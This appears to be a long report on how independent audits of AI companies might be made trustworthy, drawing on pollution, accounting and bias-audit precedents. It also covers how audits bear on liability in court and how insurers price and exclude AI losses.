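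The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the effect was much clearer for water than for air. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The researchers attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. A factory slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor told the truth.

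More honest auditing of AI companies might also reduce serious breaches more than smaller ones. A company that expects a penalty for a serious breach has a reason to fix it before the auditor arrives. If the attorney general ignores smaller breaches, reporting them accurately may change very little.

#### What the trial leaves open

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. At factories under the old rules, auditors also seemed to report more accurately when an engineer had recently checked their work. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

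Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because an engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney and compare the two readings. Two honest AI auditors could disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and no lab test could resolve the disagreement.

#### Honest auditors in a bad market

A few auditors were accurate even under the old system. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 audit firms that factories had chosen. Fifteen reported less pollution than the engineers found, although the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The other two showed no sign of under-reporting.

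The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that cleaner factories hired honest auditors to convince the regulator that they had nothing to hide. The evidence on pay is weak because it covers only 17 firms, but it suggests how reputation could work for AI. A careful company might choose a strict auditor to distinguish itself from its competitors, while careless companies, which most need a strict audit, would look for a more lenient one.

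In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that officials could not choose the auditor either. 3ie, an organisation that supports research on development programmes, attributes the change partly to unusual local conditions. Factories, auditors and officials broadly agreed that the old system was failing, and a court was already monitoring pollution. AI companies may be less willing to give up their choice of auditor.

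### Enron and the audit oversight board

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits by about $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Raji and colleagues note that many people blame these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing them, for the reckless accounting.

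Andersen had a great deal to lose, with worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, of which Enron provided well under 1%. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the scandal had destroyed the firm, and nearly all of its clients and staff had left.

The simple calculation at the start of this section would probably have predicted a stricter audit of Enron, because it treats the auditor as one decision-maker. The partners in charge of the audit depended on Enron far more than their firm as a whole did. A large accounting firm that audits an AI company could have the same problem if a partner's pay and promotion depend on keeping that client happy.

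Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. The Act moved the job of hiring the auditor from the company's executives to a committee of its directors, but the company still paid for the audit.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can register audit firms, set standards, inspect samples of their work, and fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on those companies, so an audit firm cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere.

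Inspections seem to have improved audits. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that auditors the board could inspect did higher-quality work than those it could not, which were mostly foreign firms. Another found that inspections led some of the weaker auditors to leave the market. But many problems remained. In 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the board's staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

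No comparable body routinely inspects the work of AI auditors. California's registry law lets officials investigate and remove registered auditors, but outsiders who see only a redacted summary are unlikely to know when to complain. Regular inspections could find careless work that nobody had reported.

### Bias audits in New York City

Raji and colleagues use the cases of two hiring-software companies, Pymetrics and HireVue, to show how a company can shape an audit without asking anyone to lie. Both companies arranged audits of their own products before any law required it. Pymetrics let its auditors work "cooperatively", which meant the company helped decide what they would ask. HireVue's auditor reviewed documents about only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read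 the results.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for race and sex bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

The main calculation compares groups' selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 28% of the women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and gets 0.70. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

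Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Auditors can also leave out data from certain periods, as long as the published results disclose this. Two auditors could therefore follow the law and reach different results for the same tool.

#### Missing audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

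These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers have wide discretion to judge whether theirs do. An employer that publishes nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones.

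Job seekers cannot be expected to find or use even the published audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of related work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute.

#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the city handled complaints and the accuracy of its checks. The Comptroller explained in a newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing.

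City officials examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits. The city has since promised to look for violations more actively.

The Comptroller's staff checked the work of the city's officials, much as the engineers checked the work of Gujarat's auditors. Government inspectors have no fees to lose, but they can still do a poor job, so somebody needs to check their work too.

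New York's experience is less discouraging for frontier AI than it may seem. The city has to find employers that use hiring software among many thousands of businesses. Illinois will have a handful of large frontier providers to watch, all of which must register with the state. Illinois could easily notice if a provider skipped its audit, but not if the audit was weak.

### The first Digital Services Act audits

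The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms, which choose and pay their own auditors. Raji and colleagues criticised the original proposal for calling such auditors independent. The final law kept the arrangement but added some limits. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the year before or after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

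The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Accounting and consulting firms had done most of the audits, and several of them, including the auditor of X, gave a negative overall opinion. This is some evidence that auditors will criticise the companies that pay them. But the rules require a negative opinion if a platform fails even one of the duties the auditor examined, so a platform can receive one despite meeting nearly all of them.

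A paid auditor may also find it easier to report a missing document than to challenge a platform's view of how its product affects teenagers. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, including some of the most disputed. Nobody rechecked the audits the way the engineers did in Gujarat, so the reports cannot show how many problems the auditors missed.

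### Ways to make AI auditors more independent

#### Assigning auditors and pooling their fees

Random assignment and central payment have the best evidence behind them, because both were part of the Gujarat trial. They also depend on each other. If a central fund pays but the company still chooses its auditor, auditors have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the company still negotiates the fee, the company can pay so little that the auditor has to do less thorough work.

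Each large frontier AI provider could pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and a public body could use the money to hire auditors at a fixed rate. The rate would have to cover the real cost of the work. In Gujarat, the fixed rate was nearly double what factories had been paying their auditors.

A purely random draw would be risky because few organisations can audit a frontier model, and one that understands computer security may know little about biological weapons. A company could also reasonably object to an auditor with poor security or close ties to a competitor. The public body could instead draw from a short list of auditors qualified for the job, and let the company reject one for specific reasons. California's proposed AB 1 would go in this direction by having the state assign evaluators.

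Even an assigned auditor has a reason to please the company it audits if it hopes to sell that company other services. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse work for clients that were willing to buy other services from them later. Car emissions stations with more to sell were also more likely to pass vehicles that should have failed. However, one study found no such effect on expert reports for companies facing a takeover. Banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit still seems sensible, although it could discourage firms that earn most of their money from consulting.

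#### Rotation

Auditors can become too friendly with a company they know well. In a study of almost 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Rotating auditors regularly should reduce this problem, but the evidence is mixed. One study of American audit firms found few benefits overall from changing the partner in charge. However, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice some old mistakes.

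Rotating audit firms means losing knowledge, and the loss could be considerable at a frontier AI company. A new auditor might spend months learning how the company trains and tests its models. The company also still chooses its auditor, so it can replace one lenient firm with another. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing false reports. For AI, it may be better to change the lead auditor every few years and keep some of the team.

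#### Back-checks

Back-checks make it more likely that somebody will discover a lenient report. In the example of the auditor with $20 million at stake, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% cuts the necessary penalty from $400 million to $100 million. A public body could achieve this without repeating every audit, but it would have to check enough of them, carefully enough to catch most serious faults.

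A second team could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests, reread some of the records and interview a few of the same employees. It would need the same access as the auditor, and the company would have to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, the team would count only large or repeated differences against the auditor.

The sample should be unpredictable, because an AI company that knows which records the second team will examine can put those in order and neglect the others. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

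Back-checks can also reveal honest disagreement. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent, and AI auditors will probably need both, because independence does not make an auditor competent. Licensing may contribute less than people expect, since several studies of accountants found that stricter licensing rules made no meaningful difference to the quality of their work.

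#### Public reports

Publishing audit reports lets other people find an auditor's mistakes. A researcher who examined how the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers monitored working conditions in factories found that its audits had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and workers that auditors saw. The firm's reports were confidential, so campaigners and other researchers could not check them.

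Publication does not always improve behaviour. Evidence is mixed on whether restaurant hygiene grades make food safer, and in some places inspectors gave almost every restaurant a high grade. Raji and colleagues suggest a public register with at least a summary of every AI audit, with more detail for regulators. The register would help outsiders compare auditors and notice one that never criticises its clients. Summaries that the audited company has written or redacted would be much less useful.

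#### Outsiders whom the company did not hire

Journalists, academics and campaigners can criticise a company without losing it as a client. Outside researchers tested Facebook's advertising system repeatedly and found that it still discriminated in job and housing advertisements after the company had said it would stop, something a single audit could have missed.

Companies often make outside research difficult. Facebook sent a legal demand to researchers at New York University who were studying its advertisements, and the German group AlgorithmWatch reported legal threats over its research on Instagram. Outsiders who develop test methods also have little control over how companies use them. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy on a test modelled on one by the American Civil Liberties Union. The test did not address the main complaint against Clearview,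 about how it had collected people's photographs.

Raji and colleagues recommend that an oversight board accredit outside auditors and arrange secure access for them. These auditors would include academics, who may prefer questions that lead to publishable papers, but also law firms, journalists and public interest groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests facial recognition through an interface that protects companies' models.

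Accredited outsiders could investigate problems outside the official audit's scope. But they choose their own subjects and often have little money, so a regulator could not rely on them to examine every frontier company every year.

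## What an audit changes in court, and when auditors are liable

An audit can end up in court years after the auditor finishes it. If an AI system injures somebody, the provider may offer the audit as evidence that it took care. The injured person may use the same report to show that the provider knew about the danger, or may sue the auditor for missing it. Courts have decided few cases about AI audits so far, but they have dealt with similar arguments in cases about tugboats, company accounts and breast implants.

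### How much an audit can count

A legislature can make an audit decisive, irrelevant or something in between.

| Effect of passing an audit | Position of the injured person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield | Cannot win compensation, apart from any exceptions in the law | California's SB 813 in March 2025 |
| Rebuttable presumption | Loses unless they bring evidence that the provider was careless | SB 813 as its author agreed to amend it in April 2025 |
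| One piece of evidence | Can win if the rest of the evidence is stronger | SB 813 as enacted; Connecticut's law in some private lawsuits |
| Irrelevant | Faces no argument based on the audit, because the court does not hear about it | Connecticut's law when the state sues |

Full shields are unusual, but they do occur. From 1996 to 2024, Michigan protected drug manufacturers from most injury claims if the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug and its label.

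#### How SB 813 changed

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, California would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged their property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it covered companies using the product as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems with the certified software in its self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

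The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. Companies that only used the product lost their protection. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption might not have changed much in negligence cases, because the claimant normally has to prove carelessness anyway. It might also have been no defense to a claim that the product was defective, because such a claim doesn't always depend on carelessness.

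By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives", according to a Senate analysis from that month. The version the Assembly considered in July stated only that failing to meet one of the new standards would not by itself make a company liable.

The enacted law keeps that rule and adds another. Under section 8898.4, reproduced by GovBuddy, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. A company therefore can't have a claim dismissed just because it passed an audit, and a claimant can't argue that the audit is irrelevant. An audit that found serious problems is just as relevant as one that found none.

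The law is less clear about which audits qualify. Earlier versions of the bill would have set up a commission to publish safety standards, but legislators removed it. The final law calls for working groups to help identify standards but does not define exactly when a standard counts as "identified". An audit that falls outside the rule might still be admissible under the ordinary law of evidence, so the uncertainty may matter less in practice.

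#### Connecticut's narrower rule

Connecticut's pilot programme for IVOs runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets a company use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the state approved the IVO to check for that kind of harm. If an IVO verified that a medical chatbot gives safe advice about drug doses, the company could cite this in a case about an overdose but not in one about a suicide.

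The pilot can also cover privacy, but a company can't cite its verification when it is sued only for a breach of privacy, or when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case. A bill in the Connecticut General Assembly (2024), which never became law, took nearly the opposite approach. It would have given some developers a presumption of reasonable care when the state took action against them over algorithmic discrimination.

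A company loses the benefit of verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The Act awkwardly provides that the whole evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a company, which, read literally, would also lift the ban on using verification against the state. In an official analysis of an earlier version, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) more sensibly interprets this to mean that the company can't use the evidence at all.

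### Arguments about a shield

Supporters of a shield want to reward companies for having audits. The reward matters most where audits are voluntary, as under SB 813. A company that hires a strict auditor pays for the work, risks leaks and creates a record of its faults. If it gets nothing in return, it may skip the audit.

A shield also gives companies certainty. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in building a frontier model, and a jury that has just heard about a death may find the danger more obvious than it was beforehand. If a provider knew which tests would satisfy a court, it could plan for them. Small companies might benefit most, since one large lawsuit could ruin them.

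Opponents reply that a legislature can require audits, as Illinois has done. The Senate committee also suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts can already take good standards into account, since a company can say in its defence that it met the standards and a claimant can explain why they were inadequate.

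The main objection to a shield is that the injured person bears the loss. The pedestrian's family in the committee's example would have had to pay for the funeral and manage without the victim's income, even though the company knew its cars were unsafe. A legislature could avoid this by creating a compensation fund, which SB 813 did not do. American law has such a fund for childhood vaccines. It restricts lawsuits against the makers but compensates injured children with money from a tax on each dose.

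Protection from liability can also discourage care. The committee noted that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for problems, because only intentional misconduct would defeat the defence. A developer would have little financial reason to do more than its certifier asked.

Finally, a shield makes a lenient auditor much more valuable. Suppose a provider expects a model to cost it $50 million in damages. A certificate that blocks every claim is worth $50 million to the provider, even if the auditor barely looked at the model. If the certificate is only evidence and reduces the expected damages by a tenth, it is worth $5 million. The provider then also has some reason to choose a strict auditor, which it lacks under a full shield, because the claimant's lawyer can expose a weak audit in front of the jury.

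Connecticut's conditions answer part of this objection. A full shield would also be less dangerous if it covered only the harms that the IVO checked and was withdrawn from companies that were reckless or misled the IVO. But these conditions would not help someone injured by a company that was merely careless.

### Why following the rules may not be enough

Where no special law applies, a company can be negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but these two tugs had no working receivers. The owner argued that most tug companies did not provide them.

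Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts must decide what care requires. Radios were cheap and reliable by then, and the danger was serious.

American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations similarly. It counts in a company's favour, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more, because regulations are often minimum standards and can fall behind the technology. Breaking a safety rule usually damages a company's case more than following one helps it, because in many states a breach can be enough to prove negligence.

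An AI provider that passed an Illinois audit could therefore still lose a negligence case. The audit would show that the provider had followed its own safety framework, but the claimant could argue that the framework was too weak. If a cheap filter would have prevented the injury, the fact that no other provider used one would be no defense. But evidence that the provider did more testing than any of its competitors would help it considerably, especially if the auditor had looked for the fault that caused the injury.

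### How a report can hurt the company

An auditor's report can be the best evidence against the company that paid for it. Suppose an auditor tells the seller of the Chicago repair agent that the agent sometimes closes complaints about carbon monoxide alarms. The company plans to fix this in six months, but the tenant is poisoned after three. The company can no longer say that the danger was unforeseeable. If it had no good reason for waiting, a jury might also award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and can far exceed the victim's losses.

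In American courts, a claimant generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it was at fault. The rule is meant to keep companies from putting off repairs for fear of looking guilty. It does not protect a company that ignored a warning it received before the accident.

The law firm Cooley warns that Illinois audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. California's registry law will also require detailed reports from 2029. According to the text published by CalMatters, a registered auditor's report must describe the faults found and, where appropriate, reasonable ways to fix them, as well as what the auditor did not examine and where access was inadequate. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, so they should still exist if a case comes to court years after the audit.

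#### Legal privilege

Companies can keep some documents out of court through legal privilege. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule protects material that somebody prepared because they expected a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire outside investigators, hoping the investigators' report will be privileged.

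Having lawyers hire the investigator does not always keep the report from opponents in a lawsuit. After hackers stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

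An audit required by statute would be even harder to keep secret, because the company needs it to comply with the law. Privilege also protects only communications, not the facts they describe, so an engineer who knows that the agent ignores alarms can't refuse to say so in court just because she told the company's lawyer.

Trying to preserve legal privilege can make an investigation less useful. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with people who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a final report, and restricted who could read the findings, so the engineers who had to prevent the next breach might never see them. An AI company that handled its audits this way would have fewer embarrassing documents, but the same faults could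 injure more people.

A company can reduce the risk by having its lawyers give separate, confidential advice on what the findings mean legally, while the auditor's report goes to the engineers and directors. It should then record what it did about each problem and why. A report that describes ten faults is much less damaging in court if the company can show that it fixed nine and had a sensible reason for delaying the tenth.

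### Who can sue a careless auditor

The company that hired the auditor can usually sue for breach of contract or negligence, though the contract may cap the damages. It is harder for people outside the contract to sue successfully, particularly if they lost only money.

#### Lenders and investors

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) concerned an audit of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, by the accounting firm Touche, Niven. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at more than $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 copies and knew that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors. Ultramares relied on the audit when it lent Stern money, and it lost that money. Touche had not known that Ultramares would rely on the audit.

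New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not sue Touche for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that otherwise a single mistake could expose an auditor to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a claim for fraud, which Cardozo said an auditor commits if it certifies accounts without genuinely believing they are accurate. A very careless audit can be evidence that the auditor lacked that belief.

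American states still differ on who can sue an auditor over a report. New York requires a close link between the auditor and the person who relied on the report. Many other states also allow claims from a limited group of people who the auditor knew would receive the report for a particular purpose.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, took a similar approach in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The court held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty, even if it had been careless. The law requires audits so that shareholders can supervise a company's directors, not so that investors can decide whether to buy the company. Caparo might have had a claim if the auditor had known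 that Caparo would receive the accounts and rely on them for the takeover.

These decisions would make it difficult for most investors to sue over an AI audit that the provider had posted on its website. A bank would have a better chance if the auditor had written the report for that bank to use when choosing a model.

#### People who suffer injuries

Courts are more willing to let someone sue an inspector over a physical injury, because the number of possible claims is easier to predict and the victim often had no chance to protect themselves by contract.

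In 1967 an American federal court allowed a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher to pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. Two years later a California court allowed a similar claim against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. A woman said she had slipped because shoes with the magazine's seal of approval were dangerously smooth. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an English court held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed.

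An injured person still has to show that the auditor took on a responsibility relevant to their safety. American courts often ask whether the auditor increased the danger, took over a duty that someone else owed the victim, or led someone to rely on its work. An auditor that only checks whether a company published its reports on time would probably not be liable for a faulty model.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

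The best-known European litigation against a product certifier concerns a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For years it secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and a court later sent its founder to prison for fraud.

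Many women had little chance of compensation from PIP, so they sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had checked PIP's quality system under EU law. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2010, and told PIP about every visit in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that EU rules had not required these checks.

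#### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required.

The EU court's ruling in *Schmitt* (2017) had three main parts:

- A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records.
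- If it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to carry out its duties.
- The rules on notified bodies existed to protect patients, but this did not automatically give patients a right to compensation. National law decided when a careless notified body had to pay.

Schmitt lost when her case returned to Germany, because the court found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. But in another case in 2020, the same court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body that had broken its duties.

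#### The French decisions

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held that it was in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. In October 2018 France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which held in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. By then, more than ten years after the fraud came to light, many women were still waiting for a final decision on their compensation.

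The German and French courts considered the same certifier under much the same EU rules but reached different results. An AI company's customers could likewise get different results in different countries. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless a member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself, so its drafters must have expected some claims. But the Act does not specify when an injured person can sue one, and national courts will probably have to decide.

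The case also shows the danger of announcing every inspection. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of many medical devices at least once every five years.

### How much liability auditors should face

The threat of lawsuits gives auditors who depend on their clients' fees a reason to be careful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups say AI auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. These groups' members would be the auditors' clients, so they would benefit from being able to recover money after a bad audit.

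However, unlimited liability could backfire. Some of the few organisations that can audit a frontier model are small non-profits. If one mistake could bankrupt them, they might refuse the riskiest work or add so many caveats that their reports become useless. The FRONTIER Act would go to the other extreme by giving licensed IVOs near-immunity. A reasonable compromise would be to cap damages for honest mistakes but not for recklessness. This would keep some pressure on auditors without driving most of them out of the market.

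California's AB 1405 doesn't specify whether an injured person can sue a registered auditor, but it requires auditors to follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist and to use people with the right skills. A claimant could argue that these duties describe the care a competent auditor should take.

### An example: the missing allergy

Suppose the company that sells the hospital's record summariser hires an auditor for $400,000. The auditor agrees to check whether summaries leave out information that doctors need for safe treatment. It tests the software only on short records. It sees a folder of complaints about allergies missing from summaries of long records, but doesn't open it. It reports finding no serious problems. The software company sends the report to the hospital, which buys the software and skips its own tests. A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and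 he suffers $3 million in losses.

His claim against the software company would depend on how the law treated the audit. Under SB 813's original shield, he would almost certainly get nothing from either the software company or the hospital if an approved auditor had certified the product. Under the later presumption, the complaints would help him show that the company had been careless. Under the law California actually passed, the jury could hear about both the audit and the unopened folder. In Connecticut, the company could use its verification only if an approved IVO had carried it out and missing allergies were within that IVO's approved scope. The company could not use the verification if it had misled the IVO about the complaints.

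If the software company goes bankrupt, the patient might sue the auditor. An American court would probably take into account that the auditor had agreed to check for exactly this danger and that the hospital had relied on its report instead of running its own tests. The patient would still have to prove that a proper audit would have prevented his injury. He should be able to do so if the software company would have fixed the fault or the hospital would have refused to buy the software. He would have a much weaker case if the hospital had never read the report.

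The hospital might also sue the auditor to recover the cost of replacing the software. Under *Ultramares* and *Caparo*, its chances would depend largely on whether the auditor knew that this hospital would receive the report and use it to decide whether to buy. An investor who had bought shares in the software company after reading the report online would probably lose.

In the EU, the auditor might be a notified body, because this is medical software. *Schmitt* dealt with an older law on medical devices, but a court might well apply the same reasoning. The auditor might not have had to search the company's complaints if it had no reason to. But once it knew that the folder contained reports of missing allergies, not reading them would be hard to justify.

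The result could also be different if the auditor had stated plainly that it had not tested long records. The hospital would then have known to test them itself, and would find it harder to blame the auditor if it had not done so.

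## How insurers price, cover and exclude AI losses

The patient harmed by the missing allergy could win in court and still collect nothing if the software company were bankrupt and the auditor had little money. Liability insurance pays much of the compensation that companies owe to people they injure. American insurers have been seeking approval to exclude AI, so many companies now have to check whether their policies still cover it.

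### From application to claim

Suppose the hospital wants insurance against injuries involving its record summariser. It fills in an application describing what the software does, how many patients it affects and whether doctors check the summaries. An underwriter, who decides which risks the insurer accepts, uses the answers to set the terms. The hospital then pays a premium, usually once a year.

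The policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible, which is the part of a loss the hospital pays itself. If the hospital owes a patient $3 million and has a $250,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, the insurer pays $2.75 million. With a $2 million limit, the hospital would pay at least $1 million itself. A liability insurer usually pays for lawyers too, although under some policies their fees use up part of the limit.

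The hospital can lose its cover if it gives a false answer on the application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had falsely said it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. Travelers discovered this after a ransomware attack, and the customer agreed to give up the policy.

Coverage also depends on when the injury happens and when the victim sues. An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the victim sues years later, while a "claims-made" policy covers claims brought during the period. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2027, a hospital with an occurrence policy is still covered for a patient injured in 2026. A hospital with a claims-made policy may not be covered if the patient sues after the exclusion is added.

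### Working out a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. It also has to pay staff and brokers, and it needs a risk margin, meaning a reward for the possibility that claims turn out worse than expected. If expenses and the risk margin together take a fixed share of the premium, then:

premium = expected loss ÷ (1 − share for expenses and risk margin)

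A company with a 2% chance each year of a $5 million loss has an expected annual loss of $100,000. If expenses and margin take 40% of the premium, the insurer charges $100,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $167,000.

If the insurer lowers its estimate of the chance to 1.5% after an audit, the expected loss falls to $75,000 and the premium to $125,000. The company saves about $42,000 a year, so the discount alone pays for a yearly audit only if the audit costs less than that.

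Serious audits usually cost far more. Brundage and colleagues put even their lowest level of frontier audit at $300,000 or more. The same half-point improvement would save $300,000 a year only if the insured loss were $36 million. A company might still want the audit because it helps win customers or prevents losses above the policy's limit, but a small company is unlikely to buy one for the discount.

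### Silent AI

Most companies have not bought insurance specifically for AI. Their ordinary policies, each for a different kind of claim, may still cover an AI loss because nothing in them excludes it. Insurers and lawyers call this "silent AI".

| Policy | What it mainly covers | An AI loss it might cover | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to other people, damage to their property, and some claims such as libel | A tenant poisoned after a repair agent ignores an alarm | Purely financial losses |
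| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Customers' losses from faulty services or advice | An accounting firm's AI tool miscalculates a client's tax | Often bodily injury |
| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and some online fraud | Criminals use a faked voice to trick staff into sending money | Wrong answers from a system that nobody hacked |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Shareholders sue because executives exaggerated what the company's AI could do | Injuries to customers |
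| Employment practices | Claims by workers and job applicants | A CV-ranking program discriminates against older applicants | Claims by customers |

*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the policy that applies depends mostly on what the victim alleges. An employer would claim on its cyber policy if its hiring program leaked applicants' records, but on its employment policy if the program discriminated against them. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a company could have five policies and still not be covered for a particular AI loss. Cyber insurance has been the most stable so far.

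An insurer may also cover AI-related claims but set a very low limit on what it will pay for them. In 2025 Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, gave the example of a technology policy with a $5 million limit that allowed only $25,000 for AI-related claims.

About twenty years ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies might oblige them to pay for hacking losses, which they had not included in their prices. They excluded these losses and began selling separate cyber policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern with AI, only faster. But "silent cyber", as the hacking risk in ordinary policies was known, had already cost insurers money. In December 2025 the investment bank Evercore ISI saw no sign of insurance claims over bad output from language models, according to Musselwhite (2025), in *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions*. Insurers were excluding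 this AI risk before they had paid for it, although some claims may have been settled privately.

### The three standard exclusions

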